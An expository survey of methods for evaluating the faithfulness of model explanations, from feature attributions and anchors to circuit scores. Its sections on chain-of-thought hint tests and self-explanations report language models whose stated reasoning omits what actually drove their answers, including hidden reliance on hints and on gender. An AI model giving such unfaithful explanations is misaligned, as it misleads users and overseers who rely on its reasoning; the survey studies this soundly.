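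The gradient can be correct everywhere and still have low consistency. Suppose the lender again approves an applicant when max(u, v) is above 0.5, and u and v are evenly distributed. The lender approves 75% of all applicants. Which number is larger is independent of how large it is, so the lender also approves 75% of applicants with gradient (1, 0) and 75% of those with gradient (0, 1). The gradient's consistency is therefore 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, the same as for a constant explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, and that leaving out this constant makes consistency imperfect. Here the constant is 0 on both sides of the line u = v, so including it would not change the consistency.

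Consistency therefore measures how well an explanation identifies the prediction. It suits explanations meant to give enough information to identify it, such as rules, much better than explanations that describe the effect of small changes to the input.

### How much data the scores need

To estimate consistency from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues take each input, find the other inputs with the same explanation, and record the share of them with the same prediction. An input with no match scores 0. They then average over the sample. With n inputs, they bound the expected squared error of the estimate by

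4/n + (Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that count as matches for it. The second term covers explanations that are too rare to appear in the sample with a match. (They apply the same bound to sufficiency, but the 4/n term can then be too small, because one rare input may match every explanation in the sample and shift the whole estimate.)

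A sample of 400 inputs brings the bound down to about 0.01 when there are 64 equally common explanations, but only to 0.69 when there are 2,048. In general, the sample needs to grow in proportion to the number of different explanations.

An experiment with decision trees on the Adult income data fits the theory well. Each tree served as its own explanation, so the true consistency was 1. A small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves the estimate reached only 0.9 with 4,300 inputs. The theory predicts 0.88 for the larger tree if inputs reach every leaf equally often.

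Dasgupta and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on film reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0 | 0 |

The order of the first three is sensible, but the numbers depend on how often explanations recur as well as how good they are. Highlighting every word has a true score of 1 and an estimate of 0, because no two reviews are the same. With any two-label classifier, a constant explanation gets a consistency of at least 0.5, which here would put it above the first word and close to Anchors.

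Rounding can make explanations recur more often. Without it, the estimated consistency of SHAP on six datasets was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. With SHAP values rounded down to one decimal place, the estimate rose to 0.95 on Adult but stayed at 0 on a chess dataset, where keeping only the signs worked better. However, rounding changes the explanations, so their true consistency is no longer guaranteed to be 1.

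The scores also depend on the distribution of the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). The mix of labels alone can account for part of such a difference, since the consistency of a constant explanation falls from 0.82 to 0.5 when a 90/10 split becomes even. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness again on the population where people will use the explanations. For example, if an explanation of an animal classifier leaves out marsupials, it may be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

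*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) extends the analysis to explanations that never repeat exactly. A local explanation here is a region around x together with a simple classifier that should match the model inside it. An auditor sees only a random sample of inputs, with their predictions and explanations, and can test an explanation only if other sampled inputs fall in its region. The auditor needs an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all inputs in the smallest region.

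The region where an explanation is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is less than one input in a billion with 20 features. They conclude that applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify such explanations, and that an auditor would need more access to the model.

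### Stating where an explanation holds

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, address a weakness in their earlier method, LIME, which is that its explanations don't specify which other inputs they cover. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in other sentences, but in "not good" it doesn't. An anchor is a rule such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". Two numbers describe it:

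precision = the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction as x

coverage = the probability that an input satisfies the rule

The inputs for measuring precision and coverage come from a chosen distribution, such as variants of the sentence with some words replaced. The algorithm builds rules one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising at each step. Among the rules whose precision is very likely to be at least 0.95, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

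For the lender, the rule "u is above 0.5, so approve" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The rule "u is above 0.45, so approve" has a precision of 0.955 and a coverage of 0.55, so the algorithm would prefer it. All of this second rule's errors lie between 0.45 and 0.5, where it is wrong half the time. Because precision is an average over all the inputs a rule covers, it overstates how reliable the rule is for an applicant with u = 0.47.

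Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three models each. A simulated user's predictions were 93% to 99.7% correct when the user applied each anchor's rule wherever it held, and 66% to 81% correct when the user applied LIME explanations to every input. However, anchors covered only 1% to 29% of inputs on average. When the researchers restricted LIME to the inputs where it was most confident, so that its precision matched that of anchors, LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine comparisons. The main advantage of anchors is therefore that users can tell when an explanation applies, whereas the researchers had to look at the test data to find the right cutoff for LIME.

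They also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, or to answer "I don't know". On the Adult data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction 43% of the time and were always right when they did. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction 89% of the time and were right in 68% of those cases. The LIME group therefore predicted correctly in about 61% of all cases, compared with 43% for the anchor group, but predicted wrongly in about 28%. Which result is better depends on how serious a mistake is.

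A small set of anchors can describe much of a model's behaviour. On a dataset about reoffending, the average anchor for one of the models covered 4.8% of inputs, but ten anchors selected for their combined coverage covered about 50%. Inputs near a decision boundary remain difficult to describe this way. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions and applied to hardly anyone else.

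### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates a complex one over all inputs. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the complex model, measured for instance by the share of inputs on which the two make the same prediction.

High fidelity does not guarantee a correct account of any one input. With u and v evenly distributed, the best linear surrogate of max(u, v) is

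g(u, v) = 0.5u + 0.5v + 1/6

It accounts for 75% of the variance in the output. Its slopes equal the average gradient, so it gives the wrong effect for a small change in either number at almost every input. If the lender's customers used it to predict decisions, they would be right for 92% of applicants overall. They would be right for 96% of approved applicants but only 78% of refused applicants, who most need an explanation.

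Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that global surrogates are too simple to fully capture complex models, and that users can't tell where the imitation fails.

### Retraining after removing features

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the deletion test into a test over a whole dataset, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

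1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

Retraining avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph were removed at random. A network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

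On ImageNet and two other image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. These three methods also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the test persistently favours blurry attributions, which makes this ranking less certain.

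Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain. This matters most when features carry overlapping information, because the new network can learn to use whatever remains. The table shows this effect in the lender's decisions by comparing four ways of replacing one number in every input with the average, 0.5. The last column gives the accuracy of the best possible retrained model.

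| Number removed | Original program keeps its decision | Retrained model gives the same decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The larger (correct gradient) | 50% | 75% |
| Always v (constant explanation) | 75% | 75% |
| One at random | 75% | 75% |
| The smaller (reversed gradient) | 100% | 100% |

Without retraining, the correct gradient scores best because removing the larger number changes the most decisions. With retraining, it ties with a constant explanation and with random choice. When only the smaller number is left, the retrained model is most accurate if it approves everyone, which is right 75% of the time. ROAR still detects the reversed gradient here, but it doesn't distinguish a correct explanation from a constant one.

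ROAR is a reasonable test of whether a method finds the information in a dataset that predicts the labels. A poor result is much weaker evidence that the method's explanations misdescribe the original model.

### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, inferring from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output can be no better than guessing. Many people make this inference. A complete method's attributions sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

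For a model f with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model returns x, while another rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both attributions are 1, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. If x were an applicant's income and a higher output improved their chance of a loan, the explanations would be identical even though earning slightly more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

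Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist at any input, for any attribution and any two kinds of behaviour near that input, under two conditions:

- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image or a training dataset usually does.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are.

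They express the result in terms of a test that uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the test's lowest probability of being right over all models where the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1.

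This is a worst-case result over all the models in the class, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about the models people actually train. For a linear model, attributions give the exact effect of each feature. The result also doesn't show that the attributions are false, since an attribution of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline in both models above. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change matters.

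Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

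The theorem goes further than Han and colleagues' result that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, because it shows that the failure can occur in the neighbourhood the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value on at least a fifth of that range, so 11 random queries within the range will detect the change with a probability of at least 91%. Testing a group of features together takes far more queries, about 20,000 for ten pixels by Bilodeau and colleagues' estimate.

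### Averages, worst cases and subgroups

The average error over inputs can be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre. It is 5% if every explanation is wrong for 5% of its region, and also if one explanation in twenty is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set an error limit and report the share of inputs whose explanation has an error above it. With a limit of 10%, that share is 0% in the first case and 5% in the second.

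| Summary | Claim it supports | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | Explanations are this accurate on average for this population | Very bad explanations of a few inputs |
| Share of inputs beyond an error limit | This share of people get an unacceptable explanation | How bad those explanations are |
| Worst score found | At least one explanation is this bad | How common such cases are, and whether worse ones exist |
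| Mean score for each subgroup | Groups get equally accurate explanations on average | Bad explanations within a group |

A sample can support a claim about nearly all inputs but not about every input. If none of 300 randomly chosen inputs has an unacceptable explanation, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all inputs have one. Ruling out every failure takes a proof or a check of every possible input.

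Subgroup scores are useful when the people affected differ from the majority. Subhash and colleagues use the term homogeneity for whether a property such as fidelity is the same across groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes a measure of the largest gap between a group's fidelity and the average. For the linear surrogate of the lender, this gap is 14 percentage points when the groups are approved and refused applicants. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that such gaps can vary greatly between types of explanation on the same data, and advises checking each group's fidelity separately.

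In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare the stability of explanations across groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as race and gender. A method could give stable explanations for women overall and for Black people overall, but unstable ones for Black women. Their measure gives the most weight to comparisons involving the groups with the least stable explanations. They argue that explanations should differ between people with different features, but that their stability should not differ between groups.

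That requirement is too strong if the model treats the groups differently. If more members of one group lie near the line u = v, that group's correct gradients will be less stable, yet a constant explanation would satisfy the requirement perfectly. Averages for small groups are also unreliable, so Popoola and Sheppard pull each group's score towards the overall average by an amount that depends on the group's size and a constant λ. For a group of 50 people with λ = 50, this halves the score's distance from the overall average, which reduces the noise but also makes any real disadvantage look half as large.

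## Explanations that language models give in words

A written explanation of one answer usually implies how the model should answer other inputs. If a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and gives the reason that all birds can fly, it should also answer "yes" for penguins, and anyone can check whether it does by asking it. Comparing the wording of explanations, as a stability score would, is much less informative, because two explanations can contradict each other when they differ only by a "not", or agree when they share no words.

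### Related questions

The eagle example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They propose to measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can infer a model's answers to related questions from its explanation of one answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and explanation.
2. Have a language model read the explanation and write related questions that it should settle.
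3. Have people infer from the explanation how the model would answer each question, and drop any question for which no answer follows.
4. Put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with the inferred ones.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one.

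Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the inferred answer matches the real one. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two remaining questions

One of the paper's similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of words that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "can" and "any". The table applies this measure to three explanations of the eagle answer, given by a model that correctly identifies which birds can fly.

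| Explanation | Related questions it settles | Precision | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "All birds can fly" | Can sparrows / swans / penguins / ostriches / kiwis fly? | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| "Birds can fly, except penguins, ostriches and kiwis" | The same five | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Some birds can fly" | Can any birds fly? Can some birds fly? | 1 | 0 |

The vague third explanation has perfect precision because almost nothing follows from it. The first implies answers to many more questions, but most of those answers are wrong. Precision also depends on which questions the generator writes, since the first explanation would score 1 if the only birds in the questions were sparrows and swans. Generality doesn't depend on the number of questions, so an explanation that implies answers to two very different questions can score higher than one that implies answers to a hundred similar ones.

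Vagueness causes a different problem when the output is free text, because a prediction as vague as "the summary will mention something from the article" is nearly always right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an input only if the explanation greatly narrows the range of outputs a reader would expect.

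On yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. As a check, they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision barely correlated with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

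Some of the failures may come from a model's factual errors rather than from its explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is "Omnivores can use chopsticks", but it answers "no" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. It may not be following its stated reason, or it may have the wrong information about what pigs eat. Chen and colleagues tell people to rely on their own knowledge for anything the explanation leaves out, so precision counts both cases as failures.

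In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) derived new inputs from the logic of an explanation. If "The dog is an animal" explains why a picture supports "The dog is barking at the girl", the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". With this method, people don't have to infer the answers, but it only works for explanations that fit a few logical forms.

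### Inserted words

An evaluator can also change the input and then check whether the new explanation mentions the change. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a counterfactual test in which a program inserts words into the input until the prediction changes. If the explanation of the new prediction contains none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful. In one example, a model had to judge whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It chose "neutral". When the program inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person".

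Across three datasets, the highest failure rate among the models ranged from 37% to 59% of test inputs. These rates depend on the search, because trying more insertions finds more failures. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's reliance to other words. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway.

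The second test is similar to measuring whether a rationale is sufficient. It builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. One model predicted "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second follows from the first. On a common-sense dataset, 23% to 40% of explanations failed.

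Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that an explanation can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input, since it will then always mention the inserted word. The test also treats a change in probability from 49% to 51% as important, because the predicted label changes, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. Their correlational version measures the shift in the model's probabilities with the total variation distance,

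shift = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion and the sum runs over all labels y. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not).

Suppose a model chooses between two labels, and an evaluator inserts one word into each of four sentences.

| Inserted word | Probability of label 2 | Shift | Predicted label | Explanation that repeats the input | Selective explanation |
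| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.80 | Changes | Mentions it | Mentions it |
| joyous | 0.01 → 0.49 | 0.48 | Stays | Mentions it | Mentions it |
| local | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 | Changes | Mentions it | Leaves it out |
| quiet | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.02 | Stays | Mentions it | Leaves it out |

The counterfactual test covers only "blue" and "local". The explanations that repeat the input never fail it, while the selective ones, which leave out "local", fail 50% of the time. The selective explanations score 0.94 on the correlational test. The repeating explanations get no score, because a correlation can't be calculated when what they mention doesn't vary. If they left out one of the four words at random, their expected correlation would be 0.

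The two tests also disagreed on real explanations. These are the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which wrote its explanations after its predictions.

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the counterfactual test | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence support another?) | 29% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (multiple-choice common sense) | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 70% | 0.17 |

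ECQA looks best on the first test and worst on the second. Its explanations tend to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mention unimportant insertions nearly as often as important ones.

The correlational test requires an explanation to change when the model's response does and to leave out changes that made no difference, so a model can't pass by repeating the input or always giving the same sentence. But the test only checks whether a word appears, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would pass if it mentioned the right words. The test can also penalise a correct explanation when reasons overlap. For example, inserting "boring" into a review that already contains "awful" may barely change the model's probabilities, even if the model uses both words.

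Parcalabescu and Frank reviewed such tests in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). According to Siegel and colleagues, the two argue that many of the tests really measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. That description is fair for tests that only compare outputs, since outputs reveal little about the model's internal computation.

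### Inserted hints

The inserted text can also hint at a particular answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models such as GPT-3.5 changed their answers to match hints but almost never mentioned them in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. A second language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, which required more than repeating the hint.

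| Hint | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer, as in the earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |

When the hint was a user's follow-up "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged it close to 0% of the time. The same reasoning model can therefore look fairly faithful or completely unfaithful, depending on the hint.

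Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and, with Claude Sonnet as the judge, found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With a two-stage judging procedure, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving it from seventh place to first, while OLMo-3.1-32B fell from third to ninth. A gap of ten or twenty points between two models may therefore reflect the choice of judge more than a difference between the models.

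### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. They applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether this changes the answer the model gives without writing out any reasoning. In both tests, the reasoning counts as faithful if the answer changes.

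Many explanations that failed the hint test passed the three-dots test or the forgetting test. With Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% of them passed the three-dots test, and at least half of those that the forgetting test could evaluate passed it, for every dataset and type of hint. Explanations from a small Gemma model passed the three-dots test more often and the forgetting test less often.

They also divided the hint's effect on the probability p of the suggested answer into two parts:

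direct effect = average of p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = average of p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer even when it didn't mention the professor.

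But reasoning can influence an answer without revealing the real reason for it. If a model argues for option B because a professor favours B, its reasoning would show a large indirect effect, yet a reader wouldn't learn that the model would have argued for C if the professor had favoured C. The hint test measures whether the reasoning reveals this dependence, while the other tests measure whether the text, or the content of its steps, affects the answer. Reasoning that fails the hint test may therefore still affect the answer, and the disagreement between the tests doesn't show that the hint test is wrong.

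Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For the Gemma model with the professor hint, this probability rose steadily to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because they believe random mentions would not produce a steady rise. But if each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability also rises steadily, reaching 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89 for 16 responses. Someone who reads a single response would still have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. They also note that the curve stayed nearly flat for other hints, but random mentions could produce that too, because a 0.2% chance per response gives a probability of only 0.03 at k = 16.

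The judge in this study was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the responses that mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison on responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Comparing tests with one another can't show which is right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) presents a benchmark that uses edited models, so that researchers know which of two explanations is more faithful. It measures how often a test gives that explanation the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. A good test should score an explanation that mentions singing above one that gives another profession.

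### Whether explanations help prediction

Hint tests need models that fall for hints, and stronger models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measure how much an explanation improves predictions of the model's answers to ordinary related questions. They used records from seven datasets, including heart patients, employees and moral dilemmas. For each record, they chose another that was nearly the same, in most datasets differing in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first record, the model's answer to it and the second record. It predicts the model's answer to the second record twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

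(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. In tests on one model, the gain shrank as the second record differed from the first in more features, as expected for local explanations.

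The averages include some bad explanations. For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle applies equally to both cases, so an accurate explanation would have had to mention gender. On the moral dilemmas, the average gain was only 6%, and for one Gemma model it was −30%, meaning that its explanations made predictions worse.

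To test whether any sensible explanation would help the predictor, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for instance, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. About nine-tenths of the gain doesn't require a model to have special access to its own reasoning. That part can still be informative, since different models may well use similar criteria, but only the small remainder is evidence of self-knowledge.

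### Predictors that don't need the explanation

A capable predictor may guess a model's answer by solving the problem on its own. If the model is right 90% of the time, a predictor that always knows the right answer will be 90% accurate without reading any explanation. So a measure of accuracy with explanations, such as precision, needs to be compared with the predictor's accuracy without them.

Comparing a predictor's accuracy with and without explanations helps, but the result still depends on the predictor. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Even when each gain is divided by the room for improvement, the two predictors give different results, 34% and 23%. The ranking of the 18 models varied less, with strong agreement among the five predictors.

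Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers and found that these predictors rely heavily on solving the task themselves. Half the outputs were correct, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. With only a task description and the class names, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have anticipated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few predictions. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task was harder.

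Telling the predictor to ignore the right answer may not be enough. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses the normalised gain, instructs its predictor to predict the AI's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

When class names are hidden behind labels such as "Class_0", an explanation can also score well just by revealing what a label means. Poché and colleagues tested one that only associated Class_0 with the word "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real concept-based method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more of the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.

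*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as predicting a model's output from the input and its explanation. This test has a similar leak, because the explanation may contain the answer. Counterfactual simulation avoids this by testing predictions on a different input.

Explanations that help language models predict another model's answers may not help people as much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 answers out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some first predicted correctly, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. When language models made the predictions, explanations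 raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for strong models and 30 for weak ones. The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions, and no single way of writing them worked best in every case.

### Answers that vary on one input

Language models often choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, nobody can predict its next answer with more than 80% accuracy, however good its explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by asking two models every follow-up question many times. A predictor that always named the most common answer would have a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were nearly equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen reached 46% of its limit and Gemma only 38%. Random variation therefore accounts for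 less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score. A fully faithful explanation would mention the model's uncertainty, but Mayne and colleagues never saw one that did.

Tests that insert text have the same problem, because an answer may change by chance rather than in response to the insertion. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers changed because of randomness or small differences in the prompt, even at the least random setting. Hints typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. In the worst case, half of the changes might have happened without the hint, and an explanation that left out the hint would be correct for those answers.

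The correlational test avoids some of this noise by using the model's probabilities instead of a single answer. Those probabilities are harder to get when the model reasons first, because the probability of an answer then depends on which reasoning the model writes. An evaluator can estimate the overall probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but small samples exaggerate how much an insertion shifts them. If a model answers "yes" half the time both before and after an insertion, the rates measured from ten samples of each will still differ by about 0.18 on average. Comparing two sets of samples from the unchanged input shows how large a shift to expect by chance.

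## Circuits that hold on average and on single inputs

Tests of written explanations use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who want to explain the internal computation often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that supposedly carries out a particular task. A circuit is usually a global explanation, because it should hold for every prompt in the task. Its score is usually an average over prompts, which can be perfect even if the circuit doesn't match the model on any of them.

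### How to score a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". Researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a selection of these nodes and the connections between them, called edges.

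To test a circuit, an evaluator runs the model with everything outside the circuit disabled, a procedure called ablation. This often means replacing an activation with the value it has on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, use the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

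where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit reproduces the whole effect. Scores can also be negative or above 100%.

The program v + ReLU(u − v) computes max(u, v) using a direct connection from v to the output and a ReLU unit. How well a circuit containing only the direct connection explains the program depends on the input. With the output as m and (0, 0) as the counterfactual input, this circuit scores 100% at (0.49, 0.51), 96% at (0.51, 0.49) and 25% at (0.8, 0.2).

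### Where to take the average

There are two ways to turn results on many prompts into one score. An evaluator can average the effects first and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average:

average first: E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(N) − m(∅)]

divide first: E[(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))]

Both can hide large errors. Suppose a circuit recovers 150% of the effect on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half.

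| Prompts | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| Second half | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The circuit scores 100% by either formula but doesn't match the model on any prompt. Averaging the size of the error, |1 − faithfulness|, would give 50%, where a perfect score is 0.

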